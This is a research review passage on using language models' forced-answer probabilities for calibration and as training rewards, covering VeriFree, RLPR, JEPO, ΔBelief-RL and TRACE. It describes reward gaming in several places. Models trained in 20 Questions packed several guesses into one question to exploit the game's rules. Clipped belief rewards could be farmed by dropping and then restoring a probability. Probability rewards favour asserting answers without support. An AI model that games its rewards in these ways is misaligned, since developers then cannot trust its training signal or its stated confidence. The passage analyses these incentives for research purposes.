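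Zhao also sampled five short continuations after each step and used entropy to measure how much their answers varied. When entropy never rose from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% when it rose at least once. The size of the total fall in entropy didn't predict correctness.

*The Cost of Reasoning* comes closer to a forced completion because it tracks the probability of the model's eventual answer through the trace. This probability rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. It became a better predictor of the model's final answer, but the increase didn't help distinguish correct answers from mistakes.

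The study scores how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning was 63.6% accurate and its answer probability scored 0.43. The version trained to reason was 80.3% accurate, but its answer probability scored only 0.01. The score for agreement among ten independently sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.77, so the model's answers still contained information about correctness.

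The researchers tested whether the trace was inflating the probability by masking every mention of the predicted answer and scoring the same answer again. On a set of questions about images and general knowledge, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Late in the trace, the probability seems to depend largely on the model having already written the answer.

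*STEP* reports a similar result for text models. It averages the renormalized forced probability of the final answer over all the reasoning steps. On MMLU, this average separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.82 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.49 for the highest-probability score from the final output alone. The earlier readings apparently capture uncertainty that has disappeared by the end. However, a program can't use this average to decide when to stop reasoning, because the final answer is known only once the trace is finished.

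Stopping rules raise a further difficulty. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, the 44% error rate among the first forced answers to exceed 0.95 was an average, and it reached as much as 69% on the AIME competition problems. Error rates this high are possible even if readings of 0.95 are calibrated when pooled over all cuts. Suppose one trace gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 at 19 cuts, and another gives a wrong answer 0.95 at a single cut. Of the 20 readings, 19 are right, which is 95%. But a program that stops at the first such reading stops once in each trace, and half of its answers are wrong. A stopping rule needs calibration at the moment it stops, which is a stricter requirement. (The 0.95 in that study was also a geometric mean over tokens, so for longer answers it wasn't a probability to begin with.)

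### Recalibration

The standard repair is temperature scaling. The researcher chooses a temperature T on questions with known answers and applies it to new ones:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the listed answers. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two answers and T = 2.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76. This was the temperature that largely repaired Kadavath and colleagues' preference-trained model, and the same value worked on three different evaluations.

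Temperature scaling changes how extreme the probabilities are but never which answer is most probable. With two answers, it doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence either. It would do little to improve the late readings in Kumaran's reasoning experiments, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. The best correction there would move nearly every reading towards the average accuracy, giving the same uninformative zero ECE as in the previous example.

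A temperature fitted at the end of reasoning may be wrong for the middle. Suppose there are two possible answers, and final readings of 0.99 are right 90% of the time. A temperature of about 2.1 corrects those readings to 0.90. If readings of 0.80 at the halfway point are already right 80% of the time, the same temperature lowers them to 0.66 and makes them underconfident.

No one appears to have published this test for forced completions. The nearest evidence is an analogy from *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), which cut off a network's internal computation instead of its written reasoning. The best temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shortened depth and dropped to about 1.00 only at full depth, where the model had been trained to produce its output. In models trained with varying depths, it stayed near 1 at every depth. If reasoning traces behave similarly, a temperature correction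 fitted on finished traces would fail at any earlier cut, and training a model to answer from unfinished traces might remove the need for a correction.

A temperature fitted with one prefix looks even less likely to work with another. Mo and colleagues' two wordings often produced different answers early in a trace, and no temperature can reconcile them. A prefix that favours "1" over "0" adds to the log-odds of "1" over "0", whereas a temperature only multiplies the log-odds, so it cannot change which answer is more likely or move an even split. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrase than the base version, so the models that most need correcting may also be those whose correction depends most on the wording.

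Another approach calibrates the decision to stop reasoning instead of the probabilities. *Conformal Thinking* uses a validation set to find a stopping threshold that keeps errors below a chosen limit. The thresholds needed for the same limit differed widely between confidence signals, so a threshold such as 0.95 doesn't mean the same thing across methods. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists *Conformal Thinking* as having a statistical bound on its risk, and several rules based on answer probability or agreement as having none.

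For confident stops, *Conformal Thinking* limits the share of all questions on which the model stops and is wrong. If the limit is 5% and the model stops on only 10% of questions, half of those stops could be wrong. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the validation set. One model studied by Wang, Zhou and colleagues got 82% of the problems from its training data right when it answered at the last reasoning step, but only 42% of the test problems, so a correction fitted on the first group would be useless for the second. Wang, Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each type of prediction at each step. Anyone using forced completions could do the same for each prefix and position, counting position in tokens because the trace's full length isn't known while the model is still reasoning.

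### Is calibration evidence of belief?

An observer who only wants to know how far to trust an answer needs only calibration against correct answers. If answers assigned a probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time on similar questions, the observer can use that probability whether or not the model believes anything.

For the same reason, calibration is weak evidence of belief when the observer has supplied it. With enough labelled examples, an observer can convert almost any quantity related to correctness into a calibrated probability. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares signals from a single model with a problem's difficulty, defined as the share of other models that got it wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics, the number of tokens in the solution had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 with difficulty, while average token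 entropy had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.24. A researcher could therefore fit a well-calibrated forecast to solution length, even though the length of a solution is not a belief.

Bao and colleagues' best signal on one of the two sets was how often the answer changed when they reworded the problem. It tracked difficulty even among the problems the model had solved. This suggests that disagreement between answer prefixes may also indicate that a problem is hard, even though it makes any single reading an unreliable measure of belief. Bao and colleagues caution that their signals do not necessarily measure a single underlying belief.

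Calibration is better evidence of belief when it appears without fitting. The probabilities from Kadavath and colleagues' base models tracked the correct answers across many subjects without any correction, which suggests that they depend on what the model has learned about each question. This would count in the model's favour under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard for belief.

Poor calibration doesn't show that belief is absent. Someone who is 95% sure of their answers and right 70% of the time still has beliefs, and will bet and act on them. The ten traces in the table could come from a reasoner of this kind. It gives its current answer 0.80, becomes certain by the end, and ends on that answer 80% of the time, as coherence over time requires, but it is wrong more often than it expects. Poor calibration against correct answers is therefore evidence that the model is unreliable.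 If the model is poorly calibrated against its own final answers, that raises the question of whether the early number described its state at all, although the mismatch can also arise because the model had not yet done the calculation.

Both kinds of calibration are also measured across a set of questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that predicting which problems a model would solve didn't necessarily help to rank different continuations of the same problem. A probability can therefore be calibrated across a benchmark and still not show when a particular line of reasoning goes wrong.

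## Training on the probability of a reference answer

Calibration studies test how reliable a model's forced-answer probabilities are without changing the model. A developer can also train the model by rewarding it for raising the probability of a reference answer, which changes both that probability and the reasoning before it.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually depends on a checker, a program that compares the model's answers with a reference answer. The model writes several traces for each question, each with an answer, and training makes the traces whose answers pass more likely. Programs can compare whole numbers or run code against tests, but they are poor at determining whether two sentences about chemistry or law mean the same thing. Several research groups have therefore replaced the checker with a forced completion at the end of the reasoning. They remove the model's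 own answer, put the reference answer after the trace, and use the probability of the reference answer as the reward. This reward takes a single pass through the model to compute, and it gives graded credit even when a checker would mark every sampled answer wrong.

### The formulas

Suppose the reference answer has n tokens. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities the model gives them after the question and the trace, each with the earlier reference tokens in place, and let P be their product. The table applies five rewards to the earlier example from Yu and colleagues, with token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) after one trace and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) after another:

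| Reward | Formula | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | P | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | log P | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Per-token log-probability | (log P) / n | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | log[(P₁ + … + P_G) / G] for G traces | −3.97 for the pair | |

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a reasoning trace with the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after it. If that probability is 0.30, a checker that requires an exact match would give 30% of sampled answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, while VeriFree would give 0.30 every time. The average reward is the same, so training with either one optimizes the same objective, and Zhou and colleagues prove that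 VeriFree's training signal is no noisier than the checker's. The averages are equal only if exactly one string is correct.

The fivefold difference between the products, which led Yu and colleagues to use the mean in RLPR, matters less than it appears to. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward of all the traces for a question and divides by their standard deviation. If a third trace has probabilities (0.9, 0.7, 0.9), the gap between the first two traces is 4.5% of the gap between the worst and best under both the product and the mean, because both are linear in the one token that changes. Under the log-probability, it is 36%. The mean helps more when wording sharply lowers the probability of a single token. If one token of ten falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the product falls tenfold, while the mean falls by only 0.08.

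*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, which gives a group of traces one score and credits each trace with that score minus the score the group would get without it. In the example, the first trace gets −0.51 and the second +1.10. The method aims to make the reference answer probable on average over the model's possible traces. Averaging the log of the answer's probability after each trace underestimates the log of the average probability, and scoring the traces together narrows the gap.

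A related method, NOVER, ranks the traces for a question by the perplexity (explained below) of the reference answer, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). A reward that depends only on rank is the same whether the perplexities for two traces differ by 1% or by a factor of ten.

Most of these methods also train the model on the answer. VeriFree and JEPO make good traces more likely, and they also make the reference answer more likely after the model's trace. RLPR instead reinforces the model's own answer along with the trace, so the reference answer affects training only through the reward.

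### Which rewards favour an honest probability?

Suppose that, after all its reasoning, a model can narrow a type of question down to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Let q be the probability the model gives the first answer, with 1 − q for the second. Under a probability reward, the average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which rises in a straight line with q. Under a log reward it is

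0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q),

whose slope is zero where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), at q = 0.6.

| Probability on the first answer | Average probability reward | Average log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.984 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | −∞ |

A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true probability maximizes your expected score, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. The log rule is strictly proper, but the probability rule gives the highest expected reward for putting all the probability on the most likely answer. A model trained on it has the same incentive as Wagner and Abend's coin guesser, even though the reward looks like a measure of confidence. A forced-answer probability of 0.99 from such a model may therefore only mean that the answer was its best guess.

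The mean token probability is linear at every token, so training on it also favours certainty. The per-token log-probability is proper only when the competing answers have the same number of tokens. If the first answer is "12" (one token) and the second is "0.5" (three tokens), dividing by length cuts the second answer's weight to a third. The best q is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.82 rather than 0.6, so training favours the first answer because it is shorter.

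JEPO rewards calibration across a group of traces more than calibration within each trace. In a large group, if 60% of the traces are certain of the first answer and 40% are certain of the second, the group scores as well as if every trace had given the two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. A forced completion on any one of the certain traces would still show near-certainty.

Even a proper reward elicits the model's probability for the reference string, which can be lower than its probability for the answer. If the people who wrote the training data wrote one half as "0.5" half the time and as "1/2" otherwise, the forced-answer probability for "0.5" that maximizes the reward is half the model's probability that the answer is one half.

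### Short answers: equal success, unequal confidence

In February 2026, a team led by researchers at Meta compared these rewards directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026). They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. Two contain mathematics problems with short answers: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The other two have about 50,000 examples each, with long answers that no program can check: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs. The researchers also trained with an exact-match checker on the short-answer datasets, and on all four they trained a version to give the reference answer without reasoning.

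For short answers, the main runs used 32 traces per question and two random seeds. The researchers measured how often the model was right when it took the likeliest token at each step (greedy success) and when it sampled. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token of the reference answer. Perplexity is 1 for a model that is certain of every reference token, and higher is worse. Here are the results for Llama on MATH:

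| Training reward | Greedy success (%) | Sampled success (%) | Perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 | 327 |
| Exact-match checker | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 299 |
| Per-token log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 303 |
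| No reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 5 |

The rewards led to nearly equal success rates under greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the probability and log rewards beat the checker with 32 traces, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the two log rewards scored slightly lower, at 37.9% and 38.1% against 38.3%. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) reports similar results from a smaller comparison. With the same training data, a log reward averaged 31.49% on mathematics and science tests, and a right-or-wrong reward averaged 31.48%. On general knowledge tests, the log reward averaged 36.37% and the right-or-wrong reward 34.56%.

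The differences in sampled success and perplexity match the incentives of the scoring rules. In the two-answer example, a model that is certain of the likelier answer succeeds 60% of the time when it samples its answers, and a model with honest probabilities succeeds 52% of the time. If both take their likeliest answer instead, both succeed 60% of the time. Log rewards should therefore lower sampled success without lowering greedy success, and they did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampling explains why log rewards had looked weak on MATH in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

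Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain the perplexities in similar terms. A probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or 0, while a log reward falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. Models trained on log rewards therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer. On DeepScaleR, training Qwen with a probability reward raised its perplexity from 13.1 to 15.3, while greedy success rose from 14.0% to 38.7%.

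The study did not measure calibration error, though, and low perplexity does not imply good calibration. The model without reasoning had a lower perplexity than the one trained on probability, 2.63 against 7.14, although it solved a third as many problems. Much of the perplexity of a short answer comes from predictable notation. That may also be why the mean token probability did so well. It still rewards the later tokens of an answer when the model gives the first token almost no probability, whereas the product of the token probabilities is then close to zero.

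The researchers ran JEPO with only four traces per question. They found no strong difference from the plain log reward in greedy success and judged the extra complexity unnecessary. But their figures support the prediction about mixtures. In all four combinations of model and mathematics set, the JEPO models had higher sampled success than the log-trained models and higher perplexity after a single trace. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity was 3.41 with JEPO and 2.30 with the log reward. When the researchers averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 traces, the two methods were almost equal. The JEPO models were apparently more certain after each trace, and these certainties partly cancelled out across traces.

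### Does the reward pick out the better answers?

Before training on the mean token probability, Yu and colleagues tested how well it separated right responses from wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per question from an existing reasoning model, had people mark them right or wrong, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions with both right and wrong responses. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached an AUC of 0.61, and a language model trained as a checker reached 0.69. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the mean token probability reached about 0.90. There was less to gain on mathematics because the rule-based checker already scored 0.95.

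This is good evidence that the reference answer's probability helps predict whether a response is right. It is weaker evidence that the reward is safe to train on, because the responses came from a model that had not been trained to raise this probability. Yu and colleagues also report that the reward was almost uncorrelated with response length, but eight responses per question are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

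The choice of formula made a large difference. With the mean, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and 56.5% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. With the likelihood of the whole sequence, it scored 33.5% and 34.2%, below the 41.4% and 37.6% it scored before any training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such gap on mathematics problems, probably because of answer length. Zhou and colleagues had trained VeriFree only on references of fewer than seven tokens, while Yu and colleagues did not use that filter. With long references, however, the mean can misdirect training because it weights all tokens equally. If one token of ten decides the answer, raising the nine routine ones from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 0.225 to the reward, while raising the decisive one from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 0.08.

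To check their reward, Zhou and colleagues tracked the average probability of the reference answer across checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model. It had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and they conclude that it is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But both quantities rise during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that the probability after a particular trace measures that trace's quality. The trained model did score 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.9% for a version trained with a language model as checker.

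The readout problems of earlier sections reappear in training. Zhou and colleagues cut the trace just before the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer, because the tokenizer could sometimes merge that bracket with the answer's first character. Cutting after the complete tag made training unstable. Yu and colleagues compared three prompt templates on a smaller model and found that one of them lowered VeriFree's score by 8.0 points partway through training, while RLPR's results hardly changed.

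### Matching the wording of the reference

The reward formula implies that training can raise the reward by changing only how a model words its answers. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.80 to the answer one half, split evenly between "0.5" and "1/2". If the reference is "0.5", the reward is 0.40. A model that learns to write decimals gets 0.80 without getting better at mathematics. The model has no access to the reference while it reasons, so it can only learn habits that raise the reward across the dataset, such as a preferred notation, a typical length or a stock phrase.

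Zhou and colleagues tested how much it matters to train on a single wording of the answer. They collected several equivalent correct answers for each problem in a mathematics set and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the additional answers. Adding them improved the results only slightly, so the loss from using a single wording is small for mathematics, where an answer has few common forms. The experiment does not show how large the loss is for answers in prose.

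Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that rewards of this kind make a model overfit to the reference's wording. They had a language model reword the reference answers, checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand and tracked the log-probabilities of both versions during training. Their method adds a small bonus when the model's answer is slightly less probable than the reference, to encourage other phrasings. The model trained this way gave higher probabilities to the rewordings than the model trained with RLPR, but also to the original references. If the RLPR model had merely overfitted to the original wording, it should have given that wording the higher probability, so the result only partly supports the argument.

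Huang and colleagues report an average gain over RLPR of 9.5 points on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, but their ablation suggests that much of the gain doesn't come from the bonus. On the three tests used in the ablation, the RLPR model from the main comparison averages 52.8%, their own training run without the bonus averages 59.2%, and the run with it averages 62.6%. About two-thirds of the gap was therefore present without the bonus. The clearest sign of harm from RLPR training is in Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on a writing test fell from 66.3 to 53.5. Training with a rule-based checker lowered it much further, to 20.7.

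The main defence of these rewards is that checkers also reject valid paraphrases. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Rule-based checkers recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58% in general science. The defence holds fully against an exact-match checker, because VeriFree's reward equals the average reward that checker would give.

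The kind of reward error also matters, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that training suffers most when a model can learn to trigger undeserved rewards. Some language-model judges, for example, approve a response that consists of a single colon. A probability reward doesn't use a judge, so a model can't exploit it this way. It gives paraphrases too little credit, but this mostly weakens the training signal. When a good lenient checker exists, however, Tang and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage. Matching such a checker with a probability reward would require summing the probabilities of every answer the checker accepts, which is usually impractical. They may have seen the effect of this mismatch in one of their JEPO runs on MATH, where success according to a lenient checker fell slightly late in training. They attribute the drop to JEPO optimizing a different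 kind of match.

### Stating an answer without support

A trace that ends "so the answer is 12" makes "12" very probable whether or not the preceding lines support it. In the earlier two-answer question, a model that leaves the matter open at 0.60 and 0.40 gets an average probability reward of 0.52. If it always states the likelier answer, raising that answer's probability to 0.99, the average rises to 0.598. The average log reward falls from −0.67 to −1.85, because the stated answer is wrong 40% of the time. An unsupported statement can therefore raise a probability reward, but it can raise a log reward only if the model is right about as often as the resulting probability implies.

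This follows from the formula, but none of these studies measured whether traces supported their answers less well as training went on. We would expect the high perplexities of models trained on probability if those models often commit to wrong answers, but training the answers directly could produce the same perplexities. An exact-match checker also creates this incentive, since it rewards a lucky guess as much as a proof.

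Log rewards have a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. The part of the update that trains the answer pushes the model to write "6" after an argument for 7. In a log reward, this push has full weight whatever the trace contains. VeriFree weights it by the probability of the reference answer, so a trace that gives "6" a probability of 0.01 contributes a hundredth as much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier log-based methods did worse than checkers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues later found equal success rates, which counts against that explanation for short answers. Equal success rates don't show whether the model learns to contradict its reasoning, because the answers that contradict it can still be correct.

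### Long answers and the loss of reasoning

Researchers have observed one distortion directly. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on long answers, the successful rewards removed the reasoning. These are the results for Llama on proofs, with four traces per question:

| Training reward | Perplexity | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
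| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Per-token log-probability | 3.06 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| No reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The probability reward failed because its values were too small to learn from. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so every trace gets a reward of almost zero. On Alpaca, this reward worsened Llama's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84. The other rewards reached the same perplexity as training without reasoning because the models had almost stopped reasoning, and the few tokens left in their traces are largely formatting. On short mathematics answers, log rewards also shortened the traces at first, but the length recovered. The probability reward and the checker didn't cause this initial shortening.

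Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the untrained Llama model. On both proofs and MATH, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer traces for the same question, so a log reward initially favours short traces. On MATH, the correlation between trace length and plain probability was slightly positive. The untrained model also predicted reference proofs better directly after the question than after a trace of its own, perhaps because the trace separated the question from the answer.

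They discuss two possible reasons reasoning never became useful for long answers. Long traces may take longer to train, since it is hard to work out which of hundreds of tokens helped. But that doesn't explain why only log rewards caused the dip on short answers. Alternatively, a model writing a long answer may have time to reason internally as it writes, which a three-token answer would not allow.

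Penalties for short traces or for moving away from the original model preserved the length of the reasoning but lowered the log-probability of the reference answer. When the researchers first trained a model to predict reference answers after its own traces, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity only matched that of training without reasoning. Tang and colleagues beat that baseline on proofs with JEPO after roughly ten times as much training, so the loss of reasoning may not be inevitable. They also found that JEPO worked poorly on proofs when they divided the log-probability by length.

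The log formula also gives the model an incentive to ignore the trace. Suppose half of a model's traces give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average probability is 0.50 and the average log-probability is −1.20. If the model ignored its traces and always gave 0.50, the average probability would stay the same, but the average log-probability would rise to −0.69. *RLP* (2025), which applies a log reward during pretraining, notes that the average log reaches its upper limit when the prediction ignores the reasoning. JEPO weakens this incentive by averaging before it takes the log, and training with it on proofs preserved slightly more reasoning than training with the two log rewards. But the incentive can't be the whole cause, because reasoning was also lost in training on the mean token probability, which doesn't penalize variation between traces.

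The comparison left out a safeguard in RLPR. After subtracting the reference answer's score without reasoning, Yu and colleagues set negative results to zero. An empty trace and a long trace that makes the answer less likely then both get a reward of about zero, which removes the incentive to be short. Subtraction alone would not remove it, because the amount subtracted is the same for every trace on a question and cancels when the algorithm compares them. Without this step, RLPR scored 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 lower on Minerva, but nobody appears to have tested whether the step preserves reasoning when the answers are proofs.

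## Training on changes in answer probability during reasoning

A reward based on the reference answer's probability after a finished trace gives every step the same credit. This signal is crude when a model takes dozens of steps, such as asking a user questions or searching the web, because an attempt can mix useful and useless steps whether it succeeds or fails. Several research groups therefore measure the reference answer's probability after every step and reward each step for raising it.

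### ΔBelief-RL and 20 Questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to play 20 Questions. Each model tries to find a secret word by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions of a larger model that knows the word. The trained models write no reasoning before a question, so a step here is one question and its reply.

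Their method, ΔBelief-RL, appends the words "Is the secret" after each reply and reads the probability b that the player gives to the secret word as the continuation. The change over turn t is

ΔBelief = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁.

A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 counts the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.4, because both are fourfold (a natural log of 1.39). The method sets negative changes to zero and multiplies the rest by a weight λ. It then adds 2 for finding the word and subtracts 0.05 per turn, 1 per repeated question and 5 per invalid question.

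These are the success rates on words the models had not seen in training, in percent:

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 9.97 | 13.34 |
| Plus ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning | 16.54 | 24.36 |
| Plus ΔBelief-RL instead | 24.80 | 33.72 |

An appendix gives 35.65% for the last figure. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, found the word in 14.35% of games. The last two rows differ in more than the belief reward, because the ordinary method gives each game a single score, while ΔBelief-RL compares games turn by turn.

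The best weight was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. The raw changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so at a weight of 0.5 the largest would give a reward of 12, six times the reward for winning the game.

That range also suggests that the readout depends on more than evidence. If a player starts with 10,000 equally likely nouns and becomes certain of one, that noun's log probability rises by only 9.2, whereas a change of 24 multiplies the probability by 26 billion. The elicitation phrase is a likely cause. In a published game, the smaller model began every question with "Is the secret word", so after "Is the secret" it would usually continue with "word" rather than a guess. The readout therefore depends partly on how likely the model is to name a guess at that point. If that likelihood were constant, it would cancel in the log difference, but it probably grows during a game.

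Auzina and colleagues tested the readout in two ways before training on it. In games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, the Qwen3 models' probability for the secret word rose over time, and rose more in games that ended in success. They also had a player draft eight questions per turn and keep the one that raised the probability most, which clearly increased success. This second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection uses the secret word and could steer the game towards that word even if the probability measured belief poorly.

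The models learned to pack several candidates into one question, because the answering model ended the game as soon as a question mentioned the secret word. One question from the 4B model named six kinds of fruit. This trick exploits the rules of the game rather than the belief reward, and models trained the ordinary way could have used it too. It also can't explain all of ΔBelief-RL's advantage. In a similar game about cities, automatic checks rejected guesses that named several candidates, and the 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL still succeeded 12.6 points more often than the one trained the ordinary way.

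### When a model could farm the reward

Without clipping, the log changes add up to the net change, because every intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(log b₁ − log b₀) + (log b₂ − log b₁) + … + (log b_T − log b_{T−1}) = log b_T − log b₀.

A model can't increase this total by taking a detour. Clipping removes that protection, as the path 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 shows:

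| | First rise | Fall | Second rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 1.39 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Clipped | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

The clipped total equals the net change in the right answer's probability plus the sum of all the decreases. A model could therefore get more reward by repeatedly lowering and then raising that probability.

The turn penalty discourages this, but not always enough. With a weight of 0.1, the extra fall and rise in the example add 0.139 to the reward, while the penalty for the two turns subtracts only 0.10. Any swing by a factor of more than 2.7 would increase the total reward.

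Measurement noise also produces reward. Suppose a game makes no progress, but each reading of log b has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The clipped change then averages 0.56 per turn, or 0.056 after weighting, which is slightly more than the penalty of 0.05.

All this follows from the formula, but Auzina and colleagues report no case of it. In their training curves, ΔBelief-RL reduced both the number of questions and the share of repeated ones faster than ordinary training did, which is evidence against it. One reason may be that the algorithm credits each question only with its own change in probability and the outcome of the game, so a question that lowers the probability gets no credit for the later recovery. An algorithm that credited each step with all later rewards would give the model an incentive to lower the probability first.

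Removing the clipping would eliminate the incentive, but the unclipped version trained noticeably worse because large negative changes outweighed the reward for winning. Using a smooth function to squeeze the changes into a fixed range also did worse, because it reduced the differences between good and very good questions.

### Progress scored by a frozen model

Tao, Peng and colleagues (July 2026) took the readings from a copy of the model frozen before training. Their method, *TRACE*, is unrelated to the cheating detector of the same name. They trained Qwen3 models to answer questions that require evidence from several documents. The model can search a collection, open a document or look for a phrase in it, up to 60 times.

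After each of these actions, the frozen copy reads the whole transcript so far, and the program computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. The remaining gap is d = 0.1 − ℓ, where the 0.1 keeps the gap above zero. The reward for an action is

log(d before / d after),

so halving the gap earns log 2, or 0.69. These rewards add up to a quantity that depends only on the first and last readings. They also weight progress differently from ΔBelief. For a one-token answer, a rise from 0.007 to 0.07 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 both earn about 0.6, while their plain log changes are 2.30 and 0.10. This gives an action credit for settling an almost certain answer. It also gives heavy weight to late readings, which repetition of the answer in the text can inflate.

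A search may turn up only a link to the document that contains the answer. The full method therefore credits each action with a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next two actions. With the published settings, a useless search just before a decisive action gets 80% as much credit as the decisive action, if the two actions after the decisive one earn nothing. Tao and colleagues point out that the exact adding-up property no longer holds.

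On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions over a fixed document collection, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.2% before training to 30.0% with a reward for correct answers alone and 35.6% with the added step rewards. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. The smaller model's results varied with the design:

| Design of the step reward | Accuracy (%) |
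|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Plain log change | 32.4 |
| Log change divided by the remaining gap | 34.6 |
| Log ratio of the gaps | 35.5 |
| Log ratio, longest look-ahead tested | 28.9 |
| Log ratio, largest weight tested | 31.1 |
| Log ratio, scored by a copy from training step 200 | 36.1 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little. Even so, dividing by the gap did better than the plain log change, although only the plain log change adds up to a net total, so farming was apparently not what limited accuracy in these runs. The drop at the largest weight resembles the collapse of ΔBelief-RL at high λ. In both cases, the step reward seems to help only while the reward for a correct outcome dominates.

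Two cases show what raises and lowers the frozen copy's scores. One question was about the earlier name of a software company. After the first search, four actions brought little progress, and then a reworded search returned the sentence "Errplane became InfluxData in 2015" and scored 5.44. In the other case, the model already had enough evidence for the right answer when it looked for the surname "Bush" on an incomplete page and found nothing. That action scored −4.05, and the model went on to answer wrongly. The low score located the mistake, which a single score for the whole attempt could not have done.

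### Distortions that each scorer leaves open

Scores from the model in training and from a frozen copy can be distorted in different ways. When the model scores itself, the same parameters determine both its next action and the reading. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes an earlier method of this type, IGPO, which treats the reading as a fixed number during each update. Training then can't raise the score directly, but it can still raise it indirectly. If the reward for correct answers teaches the model to write "0.5" rather than "1/2", the reading for "0.5" rises on every transcript, even those with no new evidence. Identical transcripts can therefore get different scores at different stages of training.

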